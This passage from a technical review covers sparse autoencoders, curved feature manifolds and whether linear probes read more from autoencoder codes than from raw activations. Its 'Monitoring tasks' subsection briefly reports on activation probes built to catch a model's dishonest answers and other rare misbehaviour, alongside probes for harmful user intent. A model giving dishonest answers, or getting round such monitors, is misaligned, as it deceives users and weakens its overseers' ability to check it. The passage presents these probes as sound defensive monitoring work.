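Linear readability is still possible under the lemma. On the 24 by 24 grid, a probe can read a smooth function of θ₁ by assigning each landmark the function's value at that landmark's θ₁. The joint grid can also represent interactions between the concepts, but it needs many atoms, and no atom belongs to a single concept. The lemma assumes that the second concept is present in every input. If it is sometimes absent, some landmarks can lie on M₁ itself.

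Ordinary SAEs avoid the obstruction because they don't tie the weights of different concepts together, so the atoms of one concept can rebuild its part of the activation regardless of what else is present. Bhalla and colleagues also suggest a dictionary of points in which each group of weights has its own sum, but leave this for future work. If each group's weights summed to one, the dictionary would meet the condition for reading sums of single-concept functions, and two circles would again need only 48 anchors.

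### Exclusive-or features in language models

An interaction may have its own direction in the activation before any SAE is involved. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, tested this on the language model LLaMA-2-13B. The inputs were 3,000 true and false statements about the locations of cities, half of them negated. Marks put "Alice:" in front of some statements and "Bob:" in front of the others, then trained linear probes on the activations at the final full stop. The probes could almost perfectly identify the inputs that contained exactly one of "Alice:" and "not". There is no obvious reason for a model to compute this combination.

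The additive model cannot explain the result if each of the two features contributes a fixed vector of its own. Let x₁₁, x₁₀, x₀₁ and x₀₀ be the average activations for the four combinations. Under the additive model,

x₁₁ − x₁₀ − x₀₁ + x₀₀ = 0,

and the average outputs of any linear probe obey the same equation. They cannot be high for both x₁₀ and x₀₁ and low for both x₁₁ and x₀₀. The best a probe can do is get three of the four combinations right, an accuracy of 75%, which a probe for "at least one is true" achieves. Near-perfect accuracy therefore means that this difference is not zero.

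Later replications found weaker results. In the comments on Marks's post, one researcher reported that probes on another model read the Alice label and the sentiment of product reviews with over 90% accuracy each, but their XOR with at most 75%. Another researcher found that in Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, XOR probes exceeded 75% accuracy only in the last layer and at one point in training. The evidence better supports the claim that some models represent the XOR of some pairs of features than the claim that models represent the XOR of arbitrary features.

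One explanation is that a nonlinear layer produces interactions as a by-product. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that a wide enough ReLU layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of sparse yes-or-no inputs linearly readable. For an error of ε, the number of neurons needs to grow only as 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The probe for a pair adds the outputs of neurons whose weights for the two inputs have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of those whose weights have opposite signs, much like the four-unit probe for the two sines. The XOR of inputs a and b is then also linearly readable, because it equals a + b − 2(a AND b).

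Marks's own control suggests that chance is not the whole explanation. After Marks shuffled the weights of LLaMA-2-13B, probes could still read "Alice" and "not" separately, but they could not read the XOR better than the 75% baseline. In the comments, a test with artificial vectors and random ReLU layers recovered the XOR only when the input contained many copies of each feature. Another commenter proposed that a trained model computes one feature slightly differently when the other is present, for example because both rely on the same attention heads. Any such systematic difference would make the XOR readable. This explanation seems plausible because it requires neither pure chance nor a dedicated mechanism for computing XORs, but nobody in the thread tested it directly.

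*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) studied what a small network learns when training does reward interactions. The network had 100 inputs, three of them active at a time, and 1,000 neurons, and it had to output all 4,950 pairwise ANDs. After training, every neuron contributed to every output, instead of a few neurons being set aside for each pair. For any pair, the readout again added same-sign neurons and subtracted opposite-sign ones.

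Newgas also used this circuit to address a worry Marks had raised. If a probe is trained to detect feature a only on examples without b, "a" and "a XOR b" fit the labels equally well, but they give opposite answers when b is present. In Newgas's circuit, reading the XOR takes total weights of up to 13.3 on a class of neurons, compared with at most 4 for a single feature. A probe with a penalty on large weights will therefore usually learn the single feature.

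Large weights also make the XOR harder to read from an SAE's code. As shown earlier, moving a probe from the activation to the code can add an error of up to the probe's length times the reconstruction error, so longer probes can lose more accuracy. In Marks's data, the XOR became visible only from about the sixth principal component onwards, while the separate features were visible in the first and third. An SAE that leaves 15% of the variance unexplained could drop such a weak direction. If a probe does read an interaction from the code, the model may have already made it readable in the raw activation, so the same probe needs to be tested there too. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, adds that reading a computed feature does not by itself show that later layers use it.

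### Removing interference between directions

Sparse coding can also help when no feature is curved. Suppose each of m features has a direction of length 1, and at most k are present at once, with strengths between −1 and 1. A probe along one feature's direction returns that feature's strength plus an error, which is the sum of its overlaps with the other features present, weighted by their strengths. If every overlap is below ε/k, the error stays below ε. Garg and colleagues prove their upper bound this way, since random directions have overlaps this small once the number of dimensions is of the order of k² log m/ε².

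Their lower bound shows that choosing better probes cannot help much. With too few dimensions, every large enough group of features contains a pair in which the probe for one responds to the other by more than ε/k. By a counting argument, some probe must respond this strongly to 2k other features. At least k of these responses have the same sign, so an input containing those k features shifts the probe's output by more than ε.

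A probe can point in a different direction from the feature it detects. It has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions, and Garg and colleagues construct a case in which it is also nearly perpendicular to its own feature's direction. An SAE's encoder rows can therefore differ from its decoder atoms without either being wrong.

With nonlinear methods, the number of dimensions needed grows roughly in proportion to k instead of k². *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a million concepts, 100 of them present at once. Nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000, while a typical language model has 4,096. The two figures are 100 × ln 10,000 and (100²/ln 100) × ln 10,000. Both set the unknown constant in the bound to one, so they show how the requirements scale but not whether 4,096 dimensions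 are enough.

The figure for linear recovery also covers the worst possible combination of 100 concepts. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, instead fixes the combination, draws the directions at random and asks for success with probability 1 − δ. Without noise,

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

dimensions are enough. This grows in proportion to k, because random overlaps have both signs and partly cancel. The constants still matter. For a million concepts, 100 present, an error below ½ and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 15,300 dimensions, although it is a cautious bound.

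With 4,096 dimensions and 100 concepts present at strength 1, the interference on a single probe has a standard deviation of about √(100/4,096) = 0.156. If the probe counts a concept as present when its output exceeds ½, it is wrong about 0.07% of the time. It would look almost perfect on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. But using one such probe for each of the million concepts would produce about 700 false positives, along with the 100 concepts that are present.

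Sparse coding can remove these false alarms because it looks for a small set of atoms that together explain the activation. Matching pursuit, for example, takes the atom with the strongest response, subtracts its contribution, measures the responses to what remains, and repeats. Once it has subtracted the concepts that are present, little of the activation is left to trigger the other atoms.

An ordinary SAE gets only part of this benefit, because its encoder takes a single step. Garg and colleagues prove that adding a bias and an increasing activation function to a linear probe does not change how the number of required dimensions scales. If such a unit can detect whether a feature is present, the linear probe inside it can too, with a suitable cutoff. In the earlier example with three directions, ReLU recovered the exact strength of a feature, but a cutoff on the linear output was enough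 to detect it.

Vompa concludes that standard SAEs remain limited to linear recovery, and proposes an encoder that refines its code over several steps. This conclusion applies to single units, but a probe on the whole code combines many units, so the encoder and probe together form a network with one hidden layer. Garg and colleagues leave open the question of such decoders' capacity. The encoder also may not be the main problem, since Barin-Pacela and colleagues trace most of the SAEs' failures in their experiments to poorly learned atoms.

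A sparse code can help a linear probe by removing interference between concepts or by linearizing a curved function. On a single circle, where there is no interference, a probe on the activation fails to read sin 3θ because the function is curved. With a million concepts along straight directions, the probe fails because the other concepts interfere. A higher score on the code than on the activation could therefore come from either benefit. Varying one concept while holding everything else in the input fixed would help tell them apart, because the interference then barely changes and most of any remaining gain must come from linearization.

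The two benefits also favour different dictionaries. One standard guarantee for sparse recovery, which Bhalla and colleagues use, requires any two atoms to overlap by less than 1/(2k − 1), or 0.14 for k = 4, but neighbouring atoms in a 24-atom tiling of a circle overlap by 0.966. Confusing two neighbours does little harm, because a smooth function has similar values at both, whereas confusing atoms from different concepts can produce false alarms. A dictionary could therefore provide both benefits if its atoms were crowded together within each manifold and well separated between manifolds. The standard guarantee would not cover such a dictionary, because it sets the same limit for every pair of atoms.

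## Do trained sparse autoencoders cover feature manifolds with local atoms?

On a single manifold, an SAE's code offers a linear probe something new only if different atoms are active at different points, since otherwise the code is just a linear function of the activation. Bhalla and colleagues studied which of these happens in trained SAEs. For a manifold with embedding dimension k, they distinguish three regimes:

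- In capture, one fixed group of at most k atoms rebuilds every point of the manifold to within a small error ε.
- In shattering, many more than k atoms each cover their own patch, and the sets of active atoms at different places barely overlap.
- In dilution, there are again many more than k atoms, but the active sets overlap heavily, and some atoms respond over wide or scattered regions.

Bhalla and colleagues regard capture as the ideal, because a few atoms then describe the whole manifold. But capture is the least useful regime for a probe, because the same atoms are active everywhere on the manifold. Shattering with some overlap between neighbouring atoms comes closest to local coordinate coding. Dilution makes a code hard to interpret but need not make a probe less accurate. On the circle, a probe recovered sin 3θ as well from twelve units that were each active over 240 degrees as it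 did from twelve narrow ones.

The limit of k atoms is a little too strict for SAEs because their weights cannot be negative. A circle centred on the SAE's origin has an embedding dimension of two, but two atoms can reach only the wedge between them. Reaching the whole circle takes at least three atoms, or four if they come in opposite pairs.

### Artificial manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues first tested SAEs on data with known manifolds. They used eight shapes (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments), made six versions of each, and scaled all 48 to the same average size. They placed each manifold in its own random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Every training point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a little noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms on two million of these points, allowing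 between 3 and 25 atoms to be active at once.

The capture score is the R² of reconstructing a manifold from a few atoms, with all other entries of the code set to zero. The atoms were picked one at a time, each for the direction that explained the most remaining variance. An R² near 1 from as many atoms as the manifold's embedding dimension indicates capture.

The score peaked at about four active atoms and fell on either side. With fewer, unrelated manifolds had to share atoms. With many more, several redundant atoms responded to each point, and the codes became diluted.

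A peak at four active atoms is surprisingly low. The 48 manifolds have an average embedding dimension of about 2.6, so rebuilding four of them from fixed groups should take ten or eleven active atoms, but a budget of four allows only one per manifold. The groups were clearest in the coactivation statistics at budgets of about 8 to 16, which fits this count better, so the best sparsity seems to depend on the measure. The benchmark is also easier than a real model in one respect, because the embedding dimensions add up to 126 and the 48 manifolds therefore just fit into 128 dimensions without superposition in the strict sense.

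### Nine manifolds in Llama-3.1-8B

For the language model, Bhalla and colleagues collected activations for nine concepts: colour, temperature, age, place, day, year, formality, sentence length and political leaning. Most came from templates in which only the value changed, such as "They are {age} years old." They used the 25 SAEs described earlier, which were trained on 500 million tokens of text and have 32,768 or 65,536 atoms. These include ordinary ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, and two variants of TopK called BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK limits the total number of active atoms across a batch of inputs, rather than the number for each input. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries, and the smaller ones must also reconstruct the activations without the remaining atoms.

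Bhalla and colleagues then repeated the test with restricted groups of atoms. The variance explained kept rising as they added atoms, and levelled off only when the number of atoms was well above the embedding dimension. They conclude that current SAEs are in the dilution regime. Allowing twice the embedding dimension to accommodate opposite pairs would probably not change that conclusion, because they describe the full group in a diluted code as often about ten times larger than the embedding dimension.

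Individual atoms still respond selectively. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire's summary of a study done at the company, reports that on the temperature manifold, an atom labeled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end and an atom for extreme heat is active at the other. This resembles the most efficient code for a straight segment, in which two units point in opposite directions from the middle. For the days of the week, Bhalla and colleagues sampled points in the three-dimensional space around the manifold and marked the atom that responded most strongly to each point. Each day had its own region. The regions were angular sectors in TopK SAEs and were separated by flat boundaries in ReLU SAEs, much as the geometry of the two encoders would suggest.

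Many of the atoms for years have smooth, hill-shaped response curves that cover part of the range, but most of the SAEs also learned atoms for the last digit, which are active once every ten years. A last-digit atom is not local along the curve of years, because it responds to both 1907 and 1997, but it may still be close to the activations it responds to. Bhalla and colleagues describe the years as a helix, and if one turn spans ten years, a last-digit atom covers one side of the helix. The year would then be a sum of two concepts, digit and decade, with local atoms for each.

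That arrangement would limit what a linear probe can read. Suppose a code for one century has ten atoms for the last digit and ten for the decade, each either on or off. A linear probe can output the sum of any function of the last digit and any function of the decade. It can recover the year exactly, and the squared distance from the middle of the century with an R² of 0.95. For the label "the year is 1945", its R² is only 0.18, although a cutoff on its output would still pick out 1945. A linear probe on this kind of code can therefore fit slowly varying functions of the year well, but its fit can be much worse for sharply varying ones.

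Different SAEs matched each other much more closely on manifolds than on single atoms. Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs using optimal transport, which finds the closest overall match between two sets of points. Decoder directions matched poorly between SAEs, responses to random text matched only slightly better, and responses to points on a single manifold matched well. Some agreement is expected because all the SAEs reconstruct the same points, but the result does suggest that an unstable dictionary can still give a stable description of a manifold.

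### Finding the atoms that belong together

Anyone who studies a manifold through an SAE has to find its atoms first. Two atoms may be active together because they cover the same manifold, because their concepts tend to occur in the same texts, or because both are active almost everywhere. To separate these cases, Bhalla and colleagues fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let sᵢ be 1 if atom i is active and −1 if it is not. The model gives each on-off pattern a probability

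p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ),

where the first sum runs over all pairs of atoms. The number hᵢ accounts for how often atom i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is zero exactly when atoms i and j are independent given the state of all the others, so it ignores links that run only through a third atom. It does not remove everything unwanted, since two concepts that directly tend to occur together will still produce a coupling.

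The signs of the couplings indicate the regime. They are mostly positive in capture, where the atoms of a group are active together, and mostly negative in shattering, where one atom's activity rules out the others'. Dilution gives a mixture. Bhalla and colleagues average the signs over all pairs in a group, which gives a number between −1 and 1. This average can fail to identify capture when a group contains opposite atoms. For example, four atoms along the axes of a circle are a compact basis for it, but opposite atoms are never active together and the other pairs are independent, so the average is −⅓.

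The couplings were compared with four other measures on nine atoms, the top three each for colours, days and temperature. The couplings and the probability that one atom is active given another separated the three groups most clearly. Similarity between decoder directions did not separate them. Atoms for one manifold need not point in similar directions, since under capture they can be almost perpendicular, and under shattering, those on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. The test is small, however, and taking only three atoms per manifold may leave out the intermediate atoms that would connect its far sides in small steps.

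Engels and colleagues relied on such steps in 2024, when they found the first circles this way. They linked atoms with similar enough directions and treated each connected set as a candidate. They also used a second clustering method. They then rebuilt activations from one cluster at a time and looked for shapes that would not split into independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Among 1,000 clusters from SAEs for GPT-2, those for days, months and years ranked in the top 30 by this criterion, and each formed a circle in calendar order. Days and months also formed circles in the larger Mistral 7B.

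Engels and colleagues anticipated later work on tiling. They reasoned that if two atoms spanned a circular feature, both would have to be active at most points, so a sparsity penalty should favour many selective atoms instead. Neighbouring atoms would then point in similar directions and end up in the same cluster. The method found few other interpretable shapes, and Engels and colleagues could not tell whether the models lacked others or the search had missed them. On a BatchTopK SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, the couplings recovered the manifolds for temperature, colour and political leaning, and revealed an unexpected one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

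Engels and colleagues also saw signs that the weekday circle is continuous, because phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards the previous day. Gupta and colleagues measured this shift in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. An SAE may therefore need to cover only seven narrow regions, one for each weekday, and not the parts of the circle between them.

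Even seven regions are hard to separate in ordinary text. Gupta and colleagues found that, within the plane of the circle, activations for the same day scatter by 0.65 times the circle's radius, while neighbouring days are 0.90 radii apart. Most of the scatter comes from context, which shifts all seven days together. Subtracting that shift reduces the scatter to 0.23 radii, but an SAE's encoder receives only one context at a time and cannot subtract the shift directly. The shift is the interference that makes narrow units unreliable when several concepts add up.

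### Counting characters with ten atoms

The best example of local atoms comes from Gurnee and colleagues' study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives word fragments with no information about their length, so it must compute how many characters the current line already contains. As mentioned in the opening section, a linear probe recovers this count well, although the activations follow a curve.

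For each character count from 1 to 150, the researchers averaged the activations over many texts. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variance among these averages. To find atoms, they used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for several layers at once. Its dictionary had ten million atoms, ten of which respond smoothly to ranges of the character count. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters, and the next from about 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the count grows, and two or three of the ten atoms are active for most counts.

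Reconstructing activations from these ten atoms alone gives an average curve close to the true one, with mild kinks near the atoms. The two-neighbour code reconstructs the circle in the same way. Gurnee and colleagues compare the result to a spline, a smooth curve assembled from short pieces. They selected the atoms for their smooth dependence on the count, so the response curves alone are weak evidence. The accurate reconstruction is better evidence because it shows that the average curve can be described without a large group of irregular atoms.

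The six dimensions also leave a local code less to add than it would have on a flat circle. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the model must represent nearby counts with similar vectors and distant counts with different ones. Using 150 perpendicular directions would make this easy but take up too many dimensions. On a closed loop, the best approximation in a few dimensions keeps the strongest waves in the similarity pattern, which gives coordinates like those of the months in the opening section. In Haiku, these waves explain at most 10% less variance than the best possible directions, so several frequencies are already linearly readable from the activation.

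The model uses the curve to compare the count with the width of earlier lines. It does this in attention heads, the parts of a language model that find relevant earlier positions by taking dot products between vectors. Certain heads transform the two curves so that each count lines up with a line width slightly larger than itself, which makes the dot product large just before the line is full. The transformation raises the largest cosine similarity between the two sets of vectors from about 0.25 to almost 1. If the model stored both numbers on straight lines, it could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing past the point where they match.

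A single head is ambiguous; one, for example, responds about equally when 5 or 17 characters remain. Together, several heads with different offsets give each number of remaining characters a separate position. Near the end of the model, this number and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, so whether the word fits can be read from a simple difference between the two. A linear boundary fitted to average activations separates line ends from other positions with an AUC of 0.91. The model thus uses curved representations to make a nonlinear comparison linearly readable, with no SAE involved.

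Replacing the activation's component in the six-dimensional subspace with the average for another count changes where Haiku breaks the line, which shows that the model uses the curve. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found similar structure in openly available models, where SAE atoms have hill-shaped response curves for position, and *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) examined a helix-like count curve in Llama-3.1-8B.

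Haiku's ten atoms look much more orderly than the diluted codes that Bhalla and colleagues found. The difference could come from the concept, the layer, the larger dictionary or the method of selecting atoms, and no study has varied these one at a time. Haiku also shows some dilution. Gurnee and colleagues found three atoms for counts of roughly 20 to 45. One responds at all line widths, one mainly in wide lines and one mainly near the end of a line. The last two represent combinations of count and width, which a probe on separate groups of atoms could not read.

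### When tiling uses up the dictionary

Tiling helps a probe, but every atom an SAE uses on a common manifold is unavailable for a rarer feature. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 atoms on points from a circle. With more atoms, each responded on a shorter arc and the total loss fell slightly. As in the earlier comparison of four and twelve atoms, the loss falls because the sparsity penalty does. Adding still more atoms can reduce the penalty very little, because exact reconstruction needs an average total weight of 1.05 with 8 atoms and 1.006 with 24, and that weight can never fall below 1.

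To see when such small gains matter, Michaud and colleagues treated training as a problem of allocating atoms. Feature i occurs in a share pᵢ of inputs, and the loss on it is Lᵢ(nᵢ) if it gets nᵢ atoms. An SAE with N atoms then minimises

Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), subject to Σ nᵢ = N.

This assumes that each atom helps represent only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. A simple yes-or-no feature needs one atom, so each extra atom goes to the next most common feature. When a feature is a manifold, extra atoms may keep lowering the loss.

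Suppose Lᵢ falls as n^(−β) and the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−(1+α)). The total loss is lowest when adding an atom to any feature would reduce it equally, so the number of atoms nᵢ given to feature i is proportional to i^(−γ), with γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β). If β is larger than α, the number of features that receive any atoms grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, the most common manifolds keep a fixed share of all the atoms, and the number of features grows only as N^(1/γ). For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many atoms cover only five times as many features. One manifold can be enough to cause this. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were binary, an SAE with 100 million atoms found only 3 million features when β was far below α.

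Nobody knows α or β for a real model. Michaud and colleagues measured how often atoms are active in Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. On a logarithmic plot of frequency against rank, they found slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and took these to imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But their formula gives a slope of −(1 + α), which would make α negative. The frequencies would then fall too slowly for common manifolds to take up most of the atoms. Atom frequencies are also an uncertain guide to feature frequencies, because tiling changes how often atoms are active.

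When SAEs were trained on artificial spheres of 6 to 8 dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 atoms, with β around 0.05. But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs no longer tiled the space. The loss levelled off at about two atoms per dimension, which probably form a basis of opposite pairs.

A likely reason is that a ReLU unit's threshold is fixed while its input grows with distance from the origin. A unit with a threshold of 0.9 responds within 26 degrees of its direction at distance 1, within 63 degrees at distance 2, and not at all at distance 0.5. Arcs that tile the circle at one distance therefore don't tile it at another. TopK without biases would avoid this problem because it selects the same atoms at every distance, but Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU.

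Real features do seem to vary in strength. Engels and colleagues found that the main direction in their calendar clusters is an intensity, so the days form something closer to a cone than a ring. Gupta and colleagues found that a sentence that is ambiguous between two days moves the activation towards the centre of the circle. This variation makes runaway tiling less likely, but it also limits what probes can recover. A basis of opposite pairs is the four-atom code from the opening section, and a probe on that code recovers cos 2θ with an R² of about 0.99 but sin 3θ with an R² of 0.

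Two other findings suggest that real SAEs do not keep adding atoms to a manifold indefinitely. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of three sizes learned nearly the same response curves for the character count, so the extra atoms did not produce a finer tiling. Michaud and colleagues found few atoms with a very close neighbour in Gemma Scope. In some of the SAEs, 10 to 100 atoms had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour, and in the one they examined closely, those neighbours were never active. But this check can detect only fine tilings. On a circle, evenly spaced neighbours exceed 0.97 only when there are at least 26 atoms. Twelve atoms are enough to read sin 3θ well, but their neighbours have a similarity of only 0.87, so the check would miss them.

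### The terms of the error bound

The linearization lemma has a reconstruction term and a locality term. For a probe for one concept, the relevant reconstruction error is the error on that concept's manifold. Bhalla and colleagues average over manifolds when they report how the variance explained levels off, which could hide large differences between manifolds. In Haiku, the ten atoms closely follow the curve of average activations. But the lemma applies to single activations, and averaging over many texts cancels errors that differ between texts.

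The evidence on locality is mostly response curves, which show where on a manifold an atom is active but not how far the atom is from the reconstruction. A narrow response range, like those of the atoms in Haiku, suggests a small locality term. The term is probably larger in a diluted code, where more atoms share the weight and some respond over wide or scattered regions. Bhalla and colleagues came closest to measuring locality directly. On artificial manifolds, they divided the average distance between the points that activate an atom by the average distance between all points of the manifold. They did not report this ratio for Llama.

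The lemma also requires the weights for each concept to sum to one. For the circle with 24 atoms, the sum should be close to one, apart from the shrinkage that the sparsity penalty causes, but none of these studies reports the sum for a manifold in a language model. They also don't compute the whole bound, or compare linear probes on the code with linear probes on the activation at reading a curved function of a concept.

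## Do linear probes read more from autoencoder codes than from raw activations?

If SAE codes made nonlinear functions of the activation linear, a linear probe on the code should beat one on the raw activation when the target is such a function. When the target is already linear in the activation, the code can help only by removing interference, and it hurts if the reconstruction drops information the probe needs. Researchers have compared the two kinds of probe on more than a hundred tasks, nearly all of which involve labeling text, and the probe on the code usually ties or loses. These results are a strong argument against using SAEs to build classifiers, but much weaker evidence about linearization, because few of the tasks have room for linearization to improve the probe.

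### A comparison on 113 tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page, whether a tweet is happy and whether one sentence entails another. For each text, they took the activation at the last position in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and computed its code with public SAEs of about 16,000 to one million atoms. To train a probe on the code, they ranked the entries by how much their average values differed between the two classes, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression to those. They scored probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

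To imitate how someone would choose a method in practice, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method with the best validation score for each task and recorded its test score. They did this once with only baseline methods and once with SAE probes added. The baselines were logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks, all using the raw activation. With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower with SAE probes among the candidates than without them.

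A sparse code might help more when the training data are poor, since a probe has less room to overfit with only a handful of meaningful entries. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and the share of wrong training labels from 0% to 50%. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement on average at any setting. On eight tasks whose test texts differed systematically from the training texts, they often did worse than logistic regression on the raw activations. In one of these tasks, a single atom detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

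Some earlier results in favour of SAE probes seem to have come from weak baselines. An earlier study found a small advantage for SAE probes on one data set after taking the maximum of each code entry over all positions in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues pooled codes this way on 60 of their tasks, the share that SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. That share fell to 8.7% when they added a baseline that learns which positions of the raw activations matter. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a summary from the same project, calls the results "substantially more negative" than those in its previous post.

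The codes did better in one unusual case. About 25% of the labels in a standard data set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences were wrong, according to a majority vote of three language models. Kantamneni and colleagues trained several classifiers on the original labels and tested them on the sentences whose labels the vote had overturned. A single code entry that responds to ungrammatical text did best, a probe on 128 entries came second, and logistic regression on the activation did much worse. All three had similar accuracy on the whole data set. The single-entry classifier probably did best because it has too few parameters to learn the label errors, which would be an advantage of simplicity rather than linearization.

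### What the codes lose

Probes did better on SAEs with more active atoms per input, and they did better with 128 entries than with 16. Both patterns suggest that the codes lack information the activation contains.

Variance explained can hide such a loss. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few activation values are so large that most of the variance lies along a single direction. An SAE can score very well by reproducing that direction almost perfectly, even if it reproduces the rest poorly. In Qwen-2.5-7B, their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. If the main direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reproduces it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w) times the unexplained share of the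 total. In Gemma-2-9B, w was 0.70 at the middle layer, so an SAE that explained 90% of the total variance there, with almost no error along the main direction, would leave about a third of the remaining variance unexplained.

A probe for an ordinary concept probably depends on the parts of the activations outside their main direction. Delisle and Tan showed that removing the main direction before training the autoencoder, and adding it back afterwards, reduced the reconstruction error on the other directions by up to 33.9%. They did not measure whether probes also improved. They cite a finding that rescaling the activations to equal variance in every direction improves probes that use only a few code entries, even though it worsens reconstruction. This is consistent with probes depending on the other directions.

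### Monitoring tasks

A more practical use for probes is monitoring what users and models do. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested ways to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They cared most about prompts unlike the training examples. On these, the SAEs did worse than linear probes on the raw activations, although an interpretable code might be expected to generalise better.

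The best-known favourable case is a system that detects personal data in the traffic of AI agents at Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. Goodfire, which built the system and sells interpretability tools, reported that SAE probes cost 15 to 500 times less than asking a language model to judge each text, with comparable performance. It also found probes far more accurate than a judge when both used the same model. These comparisons support probing in general rather than SAEs in particular, because a linear probe on raw activations would also avoid the cost of a language-model judge. Goodfire also argues that earlier evaluations may have underestimated SAEs because they used clean labels and little change between training and test data. Kantamneni and colleagues did test noisy labels and changed data, though with less variety than a company's real traffic.

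Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied a setting closer to detecting rare misbehaviour, where a probe has thousands of examples of normal behaviour but only one to ten of the behaviour to catch. They trained linear probes, attention probes and SAE probes with 1,024 entries to detect spam and dishonest answers. Adding many negative examples raised the AUC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. These averages pool different kinds of probe, so they help with choosing training examples but not with deciding whether to use codes. The study also kept only examples where the model gave the right answer when asked directly, which is sensible for a monitor but favours properties the model can already identify.

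### Withheld combinations of concepts

With natural text, nobody knows the true concepts or their directions, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues built artificial activations y = Az, where the columns of A are random concept directions and z lists each concept's strength. Each activation contained at most k concepts, with strengths between 0 and 1, and had fewer dimensions than there were concepts. The label was whether the first concept's strength exceeded ½.

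In the training data, the first concept appeared only with concepts from the first half of the list. In the test data, it was always present and appeared with concepts from the second half. A probe can therefore learn during training to treat second-half concepts as a sign that the first concept is absent. This shortcut fails on the test data, where guessing would be right half the time.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared linear probes with classical sparse coding. For each input, the sparse coding solver starts with a code of zeros, then repeatedly adjusts the code's weights to reduce the reconstruction error and shrinks them towards zero. When the solver was given the true directions, a classifier using its codes reached a test accuracy of about 0.97 at every size tested, from 50 to 10,000 concepts. When the method learned its dictionary from the data, it reached 0.92 with up to 500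 concepts, compared with 0.83 for the linear probe, but was less accurate than the probe at larger sizes. SAE codes had no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size.

With 100 concepts, ten present at once, and 47 dimensions, the SAEs remained less accurate than the linear probe even with 100,000 training activations. The linear probe reached an accuracy of 0.68, and sparse coding with a learned dictionary reached 0.88 once it had 1,000 training activations.

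An SAE could fail because its atoms are wrong or because its one-step encoder selects the wrong ones. To separate these causes, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with the slower solver. They measured recovery by matching code entries to true concepts and averaging the correlations, so a score of 1 is perfect. Most SAE dictionaries scored only about 0.15 to 0.4 with either encoder, while dictionaries from classical learning scored 0.75 to 0.95. With 5,000 concepts, however, neither approach found the right directions. The typical cosine similarity between a learned atom and its true direction was only 0.2 to 0.35, and about 97% of the atoms that a TopK SAE activated were wrong.

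They conclude that the dictionary is the bottleneck, and this seems right for most of their SAEs. TopK on small problems looks like an exception, where the encoder is the bottleneck. With 100 concepts, TopK's atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true directions. The slow solver recovered the concepts from those atoms with a score of about 0.87, but TopK's own codes levelled off at around 0.35 to 0.45 in the experiment on training set size.

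The gain from 0.83 to 0.92 is evidence that a sparse code can make a label easier to read. But every concept in this experiment lies along a straight direction, and the label marks whether the concept's strength passes a cutoff. The linear probe fails because other concepts interfere, so the experiment shows that a sparse code can remove interference but does not test curved functions.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues then turned to language models, using eight text classification tasks that included occupations in biographies, ratings of Amazon reviews, programming languages and news topics. The table gives the average accuracy of a logistic probe on each kind of vector.

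| Input to the probe | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
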